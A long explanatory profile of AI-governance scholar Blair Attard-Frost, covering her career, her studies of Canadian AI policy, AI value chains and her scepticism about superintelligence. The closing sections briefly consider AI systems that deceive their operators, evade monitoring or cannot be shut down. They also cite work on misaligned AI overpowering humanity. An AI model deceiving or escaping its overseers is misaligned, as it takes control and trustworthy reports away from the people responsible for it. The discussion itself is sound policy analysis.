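# Blair Attard-Frost: career and research on AI governance

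## Who is Blair Attard-Frost, and how did her career lead from Toronto to Alberta?

Blair Attard-Frost is a Canadian scholar who studies how governments, companies and communities govern artificial intelligence. She earned a first degree in English and a doctorate in information studies, both at the University of Toronto. Since 2025 she has been an assistant professor of political science at the University of Alberta in Edmonton. She is also a Fellow of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), and in May 2026 the research organisation CIFAR appointed her to a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. In her recent work she uses trans and feminist thought to examine who holds power over AI systems and who has no say in the rules for them.

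"AI governance" is a loose term, and Attard-Frost uses it broadly. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, a talk at an event for Ontario public servants, Attard-Frost (2024) defined it as a set of practices meant to maximise the benefits and minimise the harms of AI systems. That definition covers a statute, a company's review board, or a group of workers bargaining over software that their employer wants to install. Her slides listed community-led and worker-led governance alongside the national and corporate kinds, which is unusual in a talk to civil servants.

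### The chair and the strategy behind it

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, gets its funding from the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec and from private donors. In 2017 the federal government commissioned it to launch the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, Canada's first national AI programme, with a budget of $125 million. The strategy supports research chairs and three national institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto). A second phase began in 2022 with $440 million and, according to Attard-Frost, focused more on developing particular industrial sectors. It covered commercialisation, technical standards and computing infrastructure.

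Every chair holder belongs to one of the three institutes and receives five years of dedicated funding (CIFAR, 2025). *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026), published for CIFAR on 21 May 2026, lists Attard-Frost among 42 new and renewed chairs, who brought the national total to 143. They share $24 million, an average of about $570,000 each, though CIFAR gave no individual amounts. The money helps pay for faculty and their laboratories.

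Most of her fellow appointees at Amii work on the technical side of AI or apply it in another science. The renewals include Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. But Amii had been looking beyond computer science for some time. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* that its chief executive, Cam Linke, had spoken of wanting "bilingual" people who work across two fields. On the day of the chairs announcement, Amii (2026) also announced the end of a $30 million recruitment campaign that had brought 25 researchers to the University of Alberta. Those recruits go on the tenure track and become eligible for a chair nomination. Attard-Frost fits the description, but Amii did not name the 25, so it is not certain that she was one of them.

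The appointment is somewhat ironic because her chair falls under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, in a programme that CIFAR promotes partly as a way to connect laboratories with industry. In the 2024 talk, she described the strategy and then argued, from a review of 84 Canadian initiatives, that state-led AI governance often puts the needs of industry first. She said governments tend to assume that the gains from industrial adoption will reach the rest of society, but she saw no clear evidence that they do.

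The significance of this is easy to overstate. CIFAR describes the chairs as flexible, long-term funding, and a federal agency had already paid for a good part of the doctorate in which she developed her criticisms. Scholars of public policy often rely on public funding. Nobody can judge after half a year whether the chair's funding affects what she writes.

Her chair will outlast the strategy that created it, since the terms of the chairs appointed in May run to 2031. Hemmadi, who called her a prominent voice in Canadian AI policy debates, counted those appointments among the last steps taken under the strategy. The federal government released a new national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, according to UBC News' *UBC experts on the federal government's AI strategy* (2026). The number of chairs is to rise from 143 to nearly 200 under the new strategy, according to University Affairs'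 *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* (2026).

### From English to service science

All three of her degrees are from Toronto. CIFAR's biography, *Blair Attard-Frost*, lists an honours bachelor's degree in English, writing and rhetoric, a Master of Information, and a PhD in information. It also lists a 2016 letter of achievement from Beta Phi Mu, an honour society for library and information studies, so she probably earned her master's around then.

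By 2017 she was publishing with Kelly Lyons of Toronto's Faculty of Information, who later supervised her doctorate. They worked on service science, the study of how people and organisations combine resources to create value for one another. The field's basic unit is the "service system", an arrangement of people, technology and information, such as a hospital, bank or city, that works by exchange with other systems. Attard-Frost and Lyons began with a systematic review of the methods researchers had used to analyse these systems.

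Two years later, they and a third author proposed their own method. The analyst places an organisation within its institutional arrangements (the laws, norms and conventions around it) and identifies the main components of the system. The analyst then describes the wider ecosystem of other parties, the relationships inside the organisation, and the interactions in which the parties create value together. They tried the method on a mining company to see where data-intensive technologies could bring new services into a traditional business.

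The method used for the mining company also applies easily to AI ethics. One can replace the mine with an AI system and ask who supplies the data, labour, minerals and electricity, and what each of them gets back. The answer is close to what she now calls an AI value chain, the recurring exchanges through which many actors supply resources to an AI system and receive resources from it. She wrote about the ethics of these chains with David Gray Widder. The layers of the 2019 method also have a successor, a framework for analysing AI governance at several scales that she published with Lyons in the journal *AI and Ethics*. CIFAR still lists service science among her approaches, alongside trans studies and feminist science and technology studies.

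In the early papers, she and Lyons looked for ways an exchange creates value. In the later ones, she asks who bears the burdens of an exchange and whether those people had any part in setting its terms. The papers clearly show a continuity of method, but her reasons for changing the question are harder to see in them.

### Work, funding and teaching during the doctorate

She also worked outside the university during these years. The University of Toronto's *Blair Attard-Frost*, a profile from her time as a doctoral student, credits her with a decade of research, advisory and management work, in which she led and advised teams in the public sector, academia and entrepreneurial settings. By the spring of 2025 she was describing this as ten years across academia, government and industry. The decade must therefore overlap with her studies, and her short biographies name no employers, so it is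 hard to say how much of the work was full-time or how closely it related to AI policy.

For her PhD, Attard-Frost held an Ontario Graduate Scholarship from 2019 to 2021 and again in 2024–2025. From 2021 to 2024, she held a Joseph-Armand Bombardier Canada Graduate Scholarship from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), the federal agency that funds research in those fields. The dates suggest that she began the PhD in about 2019 and had a scholarship for nearly all of it.

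She also taught during her PhD. A contributor's note from those years, Tech Policy Press' *Blair Attard-Frost*, describes her as a lecturer at Toronto and a teacher of professionals, public servants and communities outside the university. In February 2024, before Attard-Frost had finished the degree, Hendrix (2024), in *Imagining AI Countergovernance*, interviewed her for a podcast about "AI countergovernance", her term for organised opposition from communities or workers to the way an institution governs its AI.

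### The dissertation and its prize

She completed her doctorate in 2025 with the dissertation *The Impacts and Governance of Artificial Intelligence: A Transfeminist Perspective*, which uses trans and feminist ethics to examine who holds power in AI governance and who is left out of it. The dissertation also draws on information studies, organisational theory and public policy. She developed new frameworks for understanding AI governance and applied them to AI initiatives across Canada. She concluded that current approaches often favour innovation and industry over wider effects on society and the environment, and she made practical recommendations for more accountable approaches.

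In 2026 her dissertation won the CAGS-ProQuest Distinguished Dissertation Award in the category of arts, humanities and social sciences. The Canadian Association for Graduate Studies (CAGS) has given the award since 1994 for work that makes an unusually significant and original contribution to scholarship and to Canadian society. Nine judges considered 22 dissertations in her category, and the top two tied. The other winner was Ivan Shmatko, a sociologist at the University of Alberta, who had studied how the Ukrainian military held together during the Russian invasion. The science and engineering category also ended in a tie, and each of the four winners received $1,500.

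Attard-Frost's University of Alberta staff profile describes her prize as one for the most significant dissertation completed in Canada in 2025. This slightly overstates the award, since there was a tie and a second category, but her dissertation was still one of four winners out of 44 submissions.

CAGS published the result with an assessment by Joanna Redden, an associate professor of information and media studies at Western University. Redden stressed "the originality of the work" and said the dissertation advances earlier research on the gaps in AI governance, their causes, and what could strengthen oversight and widen civic participation.

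CAGS also reported that during her doctorate she wrote or co-wrote nine peer-reviewed journal articles, five book chapters and four research reports, as well as policy briefs and commentary. That is a lot for a doctoral student in the social sciences. CAGS said other authors had cited the research from her dissertation more than 300 times.

CAGS also says that this research has informed federal policy discussions. The examples are submissions to Parliament, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (which sets rules for how federal departments operate) and the federal innovation department. These submissions are good evidence that she took part in the discussions, but much weaker evidence that anyone in government changed a policy as a result.

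In advice to other students that CAGS published alongside the award, Attard-Frost called a dissertation a "gigantic, disgusting monster" in which the writer must learn to find beauty. She took the image from Susan Stryker's writing on trans monstrosity, and told students to look for good ideas in clumsy drafts.

### The move to Alberta, and a fellowship that may have gone unused

On 22 April 2025, while still a final-year candidate, she gave a job talk to the political science department at the University of Alberta in Edmonton. In her abstract, published in the university's *Job Talk* (2025), she asked why AI governance so often fails to stop AI systems from causing harm. Drawing on three studies of governance practices in Canada and elsewhere, she blamed power imbalances and a habit of making policy without the communities that AI harms. She wanted researchers and practitioners to lower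 the barriers to participation and give more attention to small governance systems that communities build for themselves. She joined the department later that year.

One of her awards, a SSHRC Postdoctoral Fellowship, does not quite fit this sequence. CIFAR and the University of Alberta both list it, and CIFAR dates it to 2025. She probably won it in the competition that closed in September 2024 and was judged in January and February 2025. SSHRC (2025) made 174 awards in that competition from 828 eligible applications, a success rate of 21%. Each award was worth $70,000 a year for two years.

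But there is no sign that she held a postdoctoral post under the fellowship. Her university profile lists her only as an assistant professor, and CAGS also says she joined Alberta in that role in the year she finished her doctorate. Winners can decline the fellowship. In a note to its list of offers from the previous year's competition, SSHRC warned that candidates had accepted or declined awards as late as the following January. The likeliest explanation is that she won the fellowship at about the time of her Alberta job talk and took the professorship instead. That is an inference from the dates, and the public record does not establish whether she ever took up the fellowship.

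### Her work in Edmonton

At Alberta she teaches courses with general titles, including topics in comparative politics, topics in comparative public policy, and readings in international studies. Their content varies from year to year, so it is hard to tell from the titles how much of her teaching concerns AI. She is setting up a new lab and is looking for a PhD student to study trans perspectives on AI policy and on the future of AI.

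She also makes science fiction and glitch art, which uses digital errors as material, about the friction between gender, technology and regulation. Her experimental web game *object.type(3)* was shown at Expanded Data, a conference hosted by McMaster University's Critical Data Studio. She was already writing as a student in Toronto, where she twice won the Norma Epstein Foundation Award in Creative Writing.

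## What did her studies find about how Canada governs AI?

Attard-Frost's criticism of Canadian AI governance rests largely on two studies from 2024. In the first, she and two colleagues reviewed what governments had put online about 84 initiatives. In the second, she and Kelly Lyons built a framework for analysing AI governance and applied it to Canada, using interviews with 20 government leaders and experts. In early 2024, she told Hendrix she had spent a couple of years surveying what was happening in Canadian AI governance, how people thought it was going and what they would do differently.

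The review found that federal and provincial governments had focused on industry, technology, research and their own administration, and had paid much less attention to ethics, education and the workforce. These findings describe the governments' stated aims and do not show how much each initiative cost or whether it worked.

### The review of 84 initiatives

In *The governance of artificial intelligence in Canada*, Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and Lyons did what they call a semi-systematic review. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every source relevant to a narrow question. They use a semi-systematic review to get an overview of a broader subject, where they can't expect to cover everything. The three reviewed web content associated with the initiatives, so they relied mainly on what the public could read about each one.

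They looked at the form of each initiative and the area in which it tried to intervene, and found a lopsided pattern in both.

| | Where governments concentrated | Where they did relatively little |
|---|---|---|
| Form of initiative | Programmes, policies, strategic plans | Ethics statements, standards |
| Area of intervention | Industry and innovation; production and use of technology; AI research; public administration | Social and workforce development services; AI education and training; digital infrastructure |

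In her 2024 talk, Attard-Frost gave examples of several of these forms. The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy is a large funding programme. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a policy that binds federal institutions. Ontario's principles for the ethical use of AI, which the province still labelled "beta" in 2023, are an ethics statement. The Standards Council of Canada runs a collaborative on standards for AI and data governance.

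These examples also show that the number of initiatives is a poor measure of effort, since a simple count treats the $440 million second phase of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy the same as a web page of principles. Few initiatives were standards, for example, but that second phase paid for work on standards. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a catalogue of national AI policies, lists standardisation among the strategy's main investments, along with talent, research capacity and commercialisation. Canada may well have been doing more on standards than the count suggests.

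What counts as "little" also depends on how much is needed. A country with dozens of industries might need dozens of industrial programmes but only one good set of ethical principles. Some of the work that seems missing may also have been going on under other names. A college that retrains office workers whose jobs are changing is doing something about AI and employment, but it may never call this AI governance. Attard-Frost told Hendrix that when a government defines AI for a policy, it also decides which problems fall outside the policy. Those decisions partly determine what a review of AI initiatives includes.

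The overall result is still plausible. Governments favoured industry both in the areas they chose and in the aims they stated, which is good evidence of their priorities. It is much weaker evidence of who benefited, and Attard-Frost claims only that clear evidence of wider benefit is missing. That gap is a reason to look for such evidence, and most of the review's recommendations follow from it.

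### Ana Brandusescu and the money

The review's second author, Ana Brandusescu, is a researcher at McGill University in Montreal. She had already studied public spending on AI in *Politique et financement de l'intelligence artificielle au Canada* (2021), a report for McGill's centre for interdisciplinary research on Montreal. According to The Logic's *Federal funding for Canada's big AI push flows to small group*, she found that federal money had gone mainly to a small group of startups and universities, and that most of the benefit went to research projects with private-sector ties.

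The review gives the stated aims of many initiatives, and Brandusescu's earlier report adds information about the funding behind some of them. The aims and the funding point towards industry. Brandusescu worked on both the review and the report, so they aren't fully independent, but they use different kinds of evidence, and it would be odd to dismiss their agreement.

Concentrated funding isn't necessarily bad, since AI expertise is itself concentrated and the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy supports three institutes by design. But Brandusescu was also concerned with accountability. She told The Logic that citizens deserve more information about which AI companies and projects the government backs, and more say in the choice, because the technology may invade their privacy or produce biased outcomes that hurt them. That argument would hold even if all the money had gone to the best available researchers.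 She later wrote about AIDA, the federal AI bill that lapsed in January 2025, in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (2025).

### Seven recommendations

Attard-Frost and colleagues ended with three recommendations for researchers and four for policymakers and public servants. Researchers should study:

- the outcomes of Canada's AI governance initiatives;
- the challenges to public trust in them;
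- whether the way initiatives represent the impacts of AI affects their outcomes.

Policymakers and public servants should:

- set measures of success for each initiative and routinely publish its outcomes;
- collaborate more directly with the public on designing and implementing initiatives;
- take account of a wider variety of AI impacts;
- launch a new initiative to develop a more unified national approach.

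The recommendation on measures of success is probably the most important, because the first recommendation to researchers depends on it. If a department never says what counts as success, an outside researcher has to invent a test, and the department can reply that it was aiming at something else. By asking for studies of outcomes, the three researchers also admit that their own review could not supply them.

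"Collaborate" has a fairly specific meaning here. In the podcast interview with Hendrix, Attard-Frost described a ladder of public participation. At the bottom is consultation, where officials ask people for their views and then decide how to use the answers. Further up, members of the public help shape a policy throughout its development, and at the top they own it completely. She said a lot of government practice stays near consultation, which some communities see as tokenistic. By that standard, another online questionnaire would not satisfy the recommendation.

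The call for a more unified approach is harder to assess. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal institutions and Ontario's principles apply in Ontario, so a person's protection can depend on which government is using the software. But the provinces have their own powers and may want different rules. One would expect many separate initiatives in a federation, and their number doesn't show how well they fit together.

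### A framework for taking a governance system apart

The second study, Attard-Frost and Lyons's *AI Governance Systems*, deals with that problem of fit. Its central idea goes back to an early conference poster by Attard-Frost, under the surname Frost. She argued that a country's policies, laws, ethical frameworks, standards and business practices together form one "AI governance system", made up of entities, relations and capabilities. She reached this conclusion by comparing Canadian and Chinese innovation strategies, reviewing AI ethics frameworks, and analyzing theories from service science, public governance and institutional studies.

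The poster is much closer to the government's own outlook than her later work is. She described the Canadian system as a network of actors that had to make the changes needed to keep Canada's lead in AI research, recruit talent, expand AI services and make the country a global authority on AI ethics, policy and standards. By 2024 she was asking whether such goals had crowded out others.

The governance framework draws on service science. Its actors, resources and networks correspond closely to the people, resources and interactions of a service system. In *A Multilayer Framework for Service System Analysis*, Frost, Cheng and Lyons (2019) tried a method for analysing such systems on a mining company. The governance framework's rules and logics resemble the institutional arrangements in that method, and its ecosystem dynamics resemble the wider ecosystem that an analyst using the method would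 describe.

The older theory defines service systems in a way that fits governance badly. In *The Service System Is the Basic Abstraction of Service Science*, they interact to create value for both sides, as when a customer pays a bank for a loan. But someone whose benefit claim goes through an automated system did not choose the system and may get nothing from it. A framework for governance therefore has to allow for relationships in which one party gains and another loses, or in which one party has no practical way to leave.

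### Twenty interviews and 610 topics

Attard-Frost and Lyons applied the framework to Canada using 20 interviews held between February and July 2023, while AIDA was before Parliament. The published data, *Canada's national artificial intelligence governance system* (2024), divide the participants into three groups: leaders of public-sector AI governance initiatives, experts employed in the private sector, and experts from universities and civil society.

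From July to October 2023, the researchers carried out a thematic analysis of the interview transcripts, grouping what people had said into 610 recurring topics across 11 dimensions. Nine of the dimensions are components of a governance system, from contexts and actors to rules and ecosystem-level dynamics. The other two cover opportunities for improvement and miscellaneous topics. The dataset lists each distinct actor, resource and network that came up. For the remaining eight dimensions, it shows how often each topic came up across the interviews.

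The main empirical result is a detailed description of the Canadian system as insiders and experts saw it in 2023, including where they thought it could improve. A topic that came up often was one many participants were thinking about, but it could still be less important than a problem only one official was in a position to notice. With 20 participants split into three groups, small differences between the groups mean very little.

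The choice of participants is a more important limitation. Attard-Frost argued in her talk that governments and industry often develop AI policy together while affected communities and workers are marginalized, but all three interview groups consist of leaders and experts. Some of the people from civil society may have spoken for affected communities, and experts can belong to them, but the study had no separate group for people affected by an AI system. It can show how people close to policy understood the exclusion of others, but it is a poor source on what the excluded people would want.

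### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making as an example

The framework is easier to judge when applied to a single initiative, such as the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which came into force in 2019 under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The directive comes with an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a tool that places a proposed system in a risk category based on its expected impacts. Each category requires particular measures to reduce the risk. The table uses the everyday meanings of the nine components.

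| Component | What it covers | In the case of the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts | The setting in which governance happens | Federal departments that automate decisions |
| Actors | Those who govern, use or feel the effects of AI | The Secretariat, departments, software suppliers, people subject to the decisions |
| Resources | What the actors rely on | The assessment tool, staff, data, software |
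| Networks | The links between actors | Ties between the Secretariat, departments and suppliers |
| Rules | What actors must or must not do | Operational requirements that vary with the risk category |
| Logics | The reasoning behind the arrangement | Risk management: identify likely harms, then reduce them |
| Functional bounds | The limits of what the arrangement covers | Automated decisions in federal institutions |
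| Evaluations | How anyone judges the system | The impact assessment and checks on compliance |
| Ecosystem dynamics | How the parts affect one another and the wider system | The effect of gaps in other laws on how much the Directive has to do |

Some of these details could go under more than one heading, which is a weakness if two analysts want to compare results. But the exercise raises the questions of who does the assessing under the Directive and who checks it, which the 84-initiative review could not. In the review's terms, the Directive is simply a policy on public administration. An official interviewed for GovInsider's *Canada tackles legacy while advancing a whole-of-government AI strategy* said that in federal AI policy, "ultimate accountability remains with individual departments and agencies", with central monitoring of compliance. A department that wants to automate a task therefore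 also answers for the risks. This may work well, since the department knows its own programmes, but it leaves the central monitors with a lot to check.

The list of actors also includes people subject to a decision. The analyst then has to find out whether they helped identify the "expected" impacts, because a harm that nobody expected will not move a system into a higher risk category.

The last row of the table matters because government agencies use AI widely. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, cites the Tracking Automated Governance register, which lists 303 applications of AI in government agencies in Canada. It criticizes AIDA because the bill, as then drafted, would not apply to government use. The Directive fills only part of that gap, since it covers only automated decision-making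 in federal institutions.

### What has happened since

Later research broadly supports the finding about priorities. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the federal government's public register of AI systems, describes Canada's flagship programmes as focused on research capacity, commercialisation, standards, talent and computing infrastructure. It also describes separate approaches to AI in government and AI in business. Attempts to pass a binding law for the private sector have stalled, and the study presents the federal register as partly making up for that gap rather than as a model for others.

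The finding on digital infrastructure is now the most out of date. The Government of Canada says it has recently invested $1 billion in AI computing through the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. That investment would add only one entry to a new count of initiatives, but it is more than twice the budget of the second phase of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The government's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page also lists a Canadian AI Safety Institute, and the national strategy released in June 2026 includes skills and infrastructure among its pillars.

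There is less sign of change on work and jobs. Attard-Frost co-wrote a paper on Canadian AI policy and jobs in September 2025. The University of Essex's *Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work* tracks Canadian policy and how unions and other groups respond to it. This research is useful but doesn't fill the gap in government services that the review identified.

The spending on computing, which is partly meant to increase national control over AI, is also a good test of the review's advice to measure outcomes. *Bureaucratic Silences* finds that the federal government still relies on externally developed tools, and argues that this undermines Canada's claim to AI sovereignty. Departments do build some tools themselves. For example, the OECD catalogue includes a translation system that Statistics Canada is developing, fine-tuned on 395,000 segments of its own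 translations. But fine-tuning adapts an existing model, so even a custom tool may depend on technology from elsewhere. Finding out whether the $1 billion has reduced that dependence would require tracking which tools departments use and who supplies them, before and after the new computing capacity becomes available.

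## What does she think AI ethics should cover, and how does she treat superintelligence?

Attard-Frost thinks AI ethics should cover everything that goes into and comes out of an AI system, including workers' wages, investors' money and the company's business decisions as well as the software's behaviour. She thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, deserves much less attention. In 2023 and 2024 she treated worries about it as present problems projected into an imagined future, and wanted researchers and governments to concentrate on the present.

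### What ethics guidelines leave out

In *The ethics of AI business practices*, published online in April 2022 and included in the journal's 2023 volume, Attard-Frost, Andrés De los Ríos and Deneille Walters reviewed 47 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, intergovernmental bodies, companies, civil society and mixed groups. The guidelines usually applied the principles of fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency to algorithms. The researchers looked for places where the guidelines also applied these principles to the businesses behind the algorithms.

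Attard-Frost and her two co-authors found some discussion of business practices, but judged them greatly underrepresented overall. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute under the same title, Attard-Frost (2022) listed 11 themes, including fair competition, diversity in hiring, internal review boards and the conditions under which a company may keep its methods secret. Some of the themes are rather friendly to industry. One of the two under sustainability is largely about keeping the AI industry supplied with knowledge and governance, which most readers would not expect from the word.

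The summary also named four harmful practices that came up most often in the guidelines:

- making business decisions on speculative benefits without evidence;
- "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to gain a competitive advantage;
- extracting value in unsustainable ways;
- choosing selectively what to disclose.

Attard-Frost pointed to Google's firing of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from its ethical AI team. A model can pass every technical test for bias while the company that made it fires the people most likely to find the next problem. Attard-Frost and her two co-authors proposed extending impact assessments to cover business decisions and audits to cover business models.

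Most of the guidelines cited in the review date from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT, so it describes an early wave of guidelines. A guideline writer could also reply that laws already deal with competition and employment, but that reply is weaker when the work crosses borders, since American labour law does little for a data labeller in Kenya.

### Intelligence as a performance

Attard-Frost's chapter "Queering intelligence" is the first in *Queer Reflections on AI* (2024), edited by Klipphahn-Karge, Koster and Morais dos Santos Bruss. She defines intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance". A person or machine processes information in a particular setting, and an audience judges the result by its own values. On this view nobody can measure the intelligence of an individual or a machine in isolation.

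Her example is a customer service chatbot. The conventional approach measures how well it understands queries and learns from them. She would also examine the values and abilities of the customers, designers and developers, because they jointly decide what counts as good performance. A manager might think a bot is clever because it closes cases quickly, even if a customer with an unusual problem finds it useless.

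She uses "queering" to mean questioning the dominant values in a definition and asking what others might replace them. She applies this to the psychologist John Carroll's model of human cognitive ability and to Alan Turing's imitation game. She objects that Carroll tests people apart from the tools and relationships they normally think with, then offers the results as guidance for education and workforce policy. In her view, Turing makes human behaviour the standard for machines and assumes that intelligent activity must be useful.

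She wrongly describes Turing's game as one in which the computer tries to tell a man from a woman. In Turing's 1950 paper, a human interrogator does the guessing and the computer replaces one of the players. The mistake doesn't undermine her main objection, since the machine still succeeds by passing for a human. She acknowledges that she analysed only a few texts and two kinds of intelligence.

### From supply chains to value chains

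*The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2024), published in *Big Data & Society* in 2025, is the fullest statement of what she thinks AI ethics should cover. Her co-author, David Gray Widder, was then at Cornell Tech in New York. He and Dawn Nafus had already studied the practices of 27 AI engineers and found that the relations between the people who build an AI system are messier and less linear than the term "supply chain" suggests. Attard-Frost brought her training in service science to the paper.

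The two describe a supply chain as moving resources one way, from producers to consumers, and stopping at the end user. A value chain is part of a wider network, and resources move through it upstream, downstream and sideways. "Value" here means whatever each party prefers or finds worthwhile, not a price, so two parties to the same exchange can value it differently.

They give the activities in a value chain three properties. The activities are situated, meaning they happen in a specific context. Labelling images in Nairobi is a different job from labelling them in Toronto, even with the same software. The activities are also patterned, meaning they can recur with some regularity, as when a developer buys computing power every month. A one-off favour between two programmers would probably not qualify. Finally, many interdependent actors create the value of these activities together, each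 from their own point of view.

ChatGPT is one of many products that Attard-Frost and Widder discuss. In a narrow supply-chain account, OpenAI collects text from the web and trains a model on it, other firms build applications on the model, and users read the output. This account is useful for tracing which company handled the data. It includes the people who wrote the text only as a source, although most of them never gave explicit consent.

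OpenAI also outsourced data labelling to workers in Kenya employed by Sama. *Time* magazine reported that they earned less than $2 an hour, and many suffered psychological harm. An analyst using the supply-chain account would count their labels as one more input, but one using a value-chain account would also have to ask what the workers got in return.

Physical resources are the easiest to overlook. Training and running a model takes electricity and water, and the hardware requires minerals, fuel for transport and eventually somewhere to dump it. Studies that follow only the data leave out these resources and the people who live near a mine or a data centre, who may be harmed without ever using the product.

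Money mostly moves the other way, from users and application developers back to OpenAI and its own suppliers. It pays for more data and computing power, which can help a few companies increase their lead. Knowledge moves in several directions. Engineers need expertise to build the model and find its weaknesses, users can tell developers how it performs, and creative workers know things about their trades that a developer may not. In the 2023 Hollywood strikes, writers and actors demanded that studios not train AI on their protected work or make them use AI without consent. The "end user" at the bottom of the supply chain may therefore be a supplier, a customer and a person whose job is at risk.

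In 2023, European and Canadian legislators were considering amendments that put duties on companies along the AI value chain, but neither set included requirements for hardware. Attard-Frost and Widder took this as a sign that both frameworks were based on an incomplete theory of what an AI system is.

Their contrast is partly a matter of definition, though. Manufacturers have for years traced minerals and factory labour through what they call supply chains, so the term isn't limited to data. The two even borrow their account of "ethical sourcing" from research on how a firm manages its suppliers. Their case is stronger as a criticism of narrow studies than of the term itself. Lawmakers must also eventually name the party that owes a duty, which is harder when the chain includes miners, artists, cloud providers and users.

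### How they chose the 67 sources

The two reviewed 67 sources to show that the theory could bring many ethical concerns together. They started from a typology by Stahl and colleagues (2022), which lists six types of benefit from AI, eight types of harm with 30 subtypes, and five "metaphysical issues" such as machine consciousness. For each concern, they noted some of the actors and activities involved, then turned those notes into search terms for two academic databases and Google.

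A source qualified if it came from a scholarly journal or from a government body, researcher or journalist with expertise in AI ethics. It also had to describe in detail a concern on the list and the actors and activities behind it. The search continued until there were enough sources to illustrate every concern.

This is purposive sampling, in which researchers use their own judgement to pick informative cases. It suits a paper that sets out a new concept, and Attard-Frost and Widder say they did not aim to be comprehensive. But it cannot show how common a harm is or which harms are worst. The sources are also a poor test of the theory, because the two chose them to illustrate an inventory they had already drawn up. Other researchers following the same steps could choose a quite different set of 67 sources.

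They made three recommendations:

- Researchers should do more empirical work on real value chains, with the people in them taking part. Studies of generative AI's effects on artists and of outsourcing's effects on marginalised workers are their examples.
- Researchers should develop systematic ways to model these chains. One candidate is the 2019 method from her work in service science.
- Everyone who supplies an AI system or receives something from it should adopt ethical sourcing, with support from standards, certification and codes of conduct.

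A company could start on ethical sourcing soon, since principles already exist for the treatment of workers and for environmental harm. The two also praise a voluntary federal guide to generative AI for covering AI literacy, professional autonomy and environmental impact together. They don't provide a way to rank concerns, so a developer who can afford either to raise labellers' pay or to cut water use this year will find good reasons for both in the paper but no help in choosing between them.

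### Her view of superintelligence

The subject was widely discussed when she took it up. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to pause "giant AI experiments", according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

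Attard-Frost (2023) responded with satire in *Artificial Intelligence in the Interregnum* on 22 November 2023. In it, the priests of a cult are conjuring an entity too complex for them to understand or control, made up of lithium mines, dump trucks, undersea cables, data centres and knowledge workers. The point of the satire is that the entity already exists and much of it is ordinary industrial equipment.

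She put the argument more directly in the interview Hendrix published on 11 February 2024. Superintelligence used to be science fiction, she said, but groups such as OpenAI were now telling people to take it seriously as a policy issue. She thought the subject gave its proponents room to speculate about the value they wanted to create, sometimes with little evidence. The feared problems seemed familiar to her, since people already struggle to explain what AI systems do, control them and avoid trusting them too much. She wanted policymakers to use present evidence to handle these problems well now, which she thought would probably lead to better outcomes later.

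Attard-Frost and Widder are blunter in the 18 September 2024 version of their paper. They call the metaphysical issues "purely speculative" and describe the ethical concerns behind them as extensions of ones that people can already observe. For example, a superintelligent agent that gathered resources and power would raise an ethical issue similar to the one raised when a few people or companies do so. They accept that value-chain methods could handle far-off harms, but refer to "speculative futures not meriting significant study".

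Their evidence on this point is thin. The inventory lists only two sources for the metaphysical issues, a recorded talk by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres and an essay by Torres. Gebru and Torres both criticize the attention that superintelligence gets. The review includes no source that argues for worrying about it, even though the metaphysical issues are the only group of concerns the review recommends largely setting aside.

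Their worry about misdirected research is a better reason for caution. They count excessive funding for the wrong problems as an ethical concern in itself, since money and attention are limited. Other critics share her suspicion of the people who promote the idea of superintelligence. In December 2025, O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* attacked technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. That may be a fair description of their motives, but a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for its own benefit.

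### Would fixing present harms be enough?

Her argument is weakest where it moves from present systems to future ones. Better methods for explaining what today's models do would probably help with stronger ones, but much of what she wants AI ethics to cover would do nothing to prevent a loss of control. A company could license all its data, pay its labellers well, run on clean power and open its books, and still train a system that deceives its operators or that they cannot shut down. Preventing that takes separate measures, such as secure containment, tests for deception, constant monitoring and a reliable way to stop the system.

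She also assumes that the same remedies will work on a larger version of a problem. Today, auditors, courts, regulators and journalists can often make up for one another's failures, but they all depend on someone being able to work out what a system did. If nobody could, they might all fail together, and more funding for any one of them would not fix it.

Waiting for evidence is also riskier in this case. A government that discovers underpaid data workers can order back pay, but people who lost control of a very powerful system might never be able to correct the mistake. It is therefore reasonable to prepare for a loss of control before there is direct evidence that it can happen, though how much to spend depends on how likely it seems.

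*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, covers the risk that misaligned AI could overpower humanity, as well as the risks of new weapons and of a takeover by the people who control superintelligence. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk text dated 14 April, Nielsen (2025) gives most weight to dangers like the last two. He sees the basic problem as the power superintelligence would give people and the easier route to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people find a rogue machine implausible and so wrongly dismiss the whole risk.

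Nielsen's version is harder for Attard-Frost to set aside because it concerns who holds power, which is her own subject. He also criticises part of the AI safety field, arguing that much of the work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

The evidence has also changed since she gave her view. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2024, and many now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers and government institutes test them for deception and for attempts to evade monitoring, and "purely speculative" no longer describes that work well. By her own rule that policy should rest on present evidence, some of it now deserves serious study. Her clearest statement on the subject is more than two years old, and she might put it differently now.

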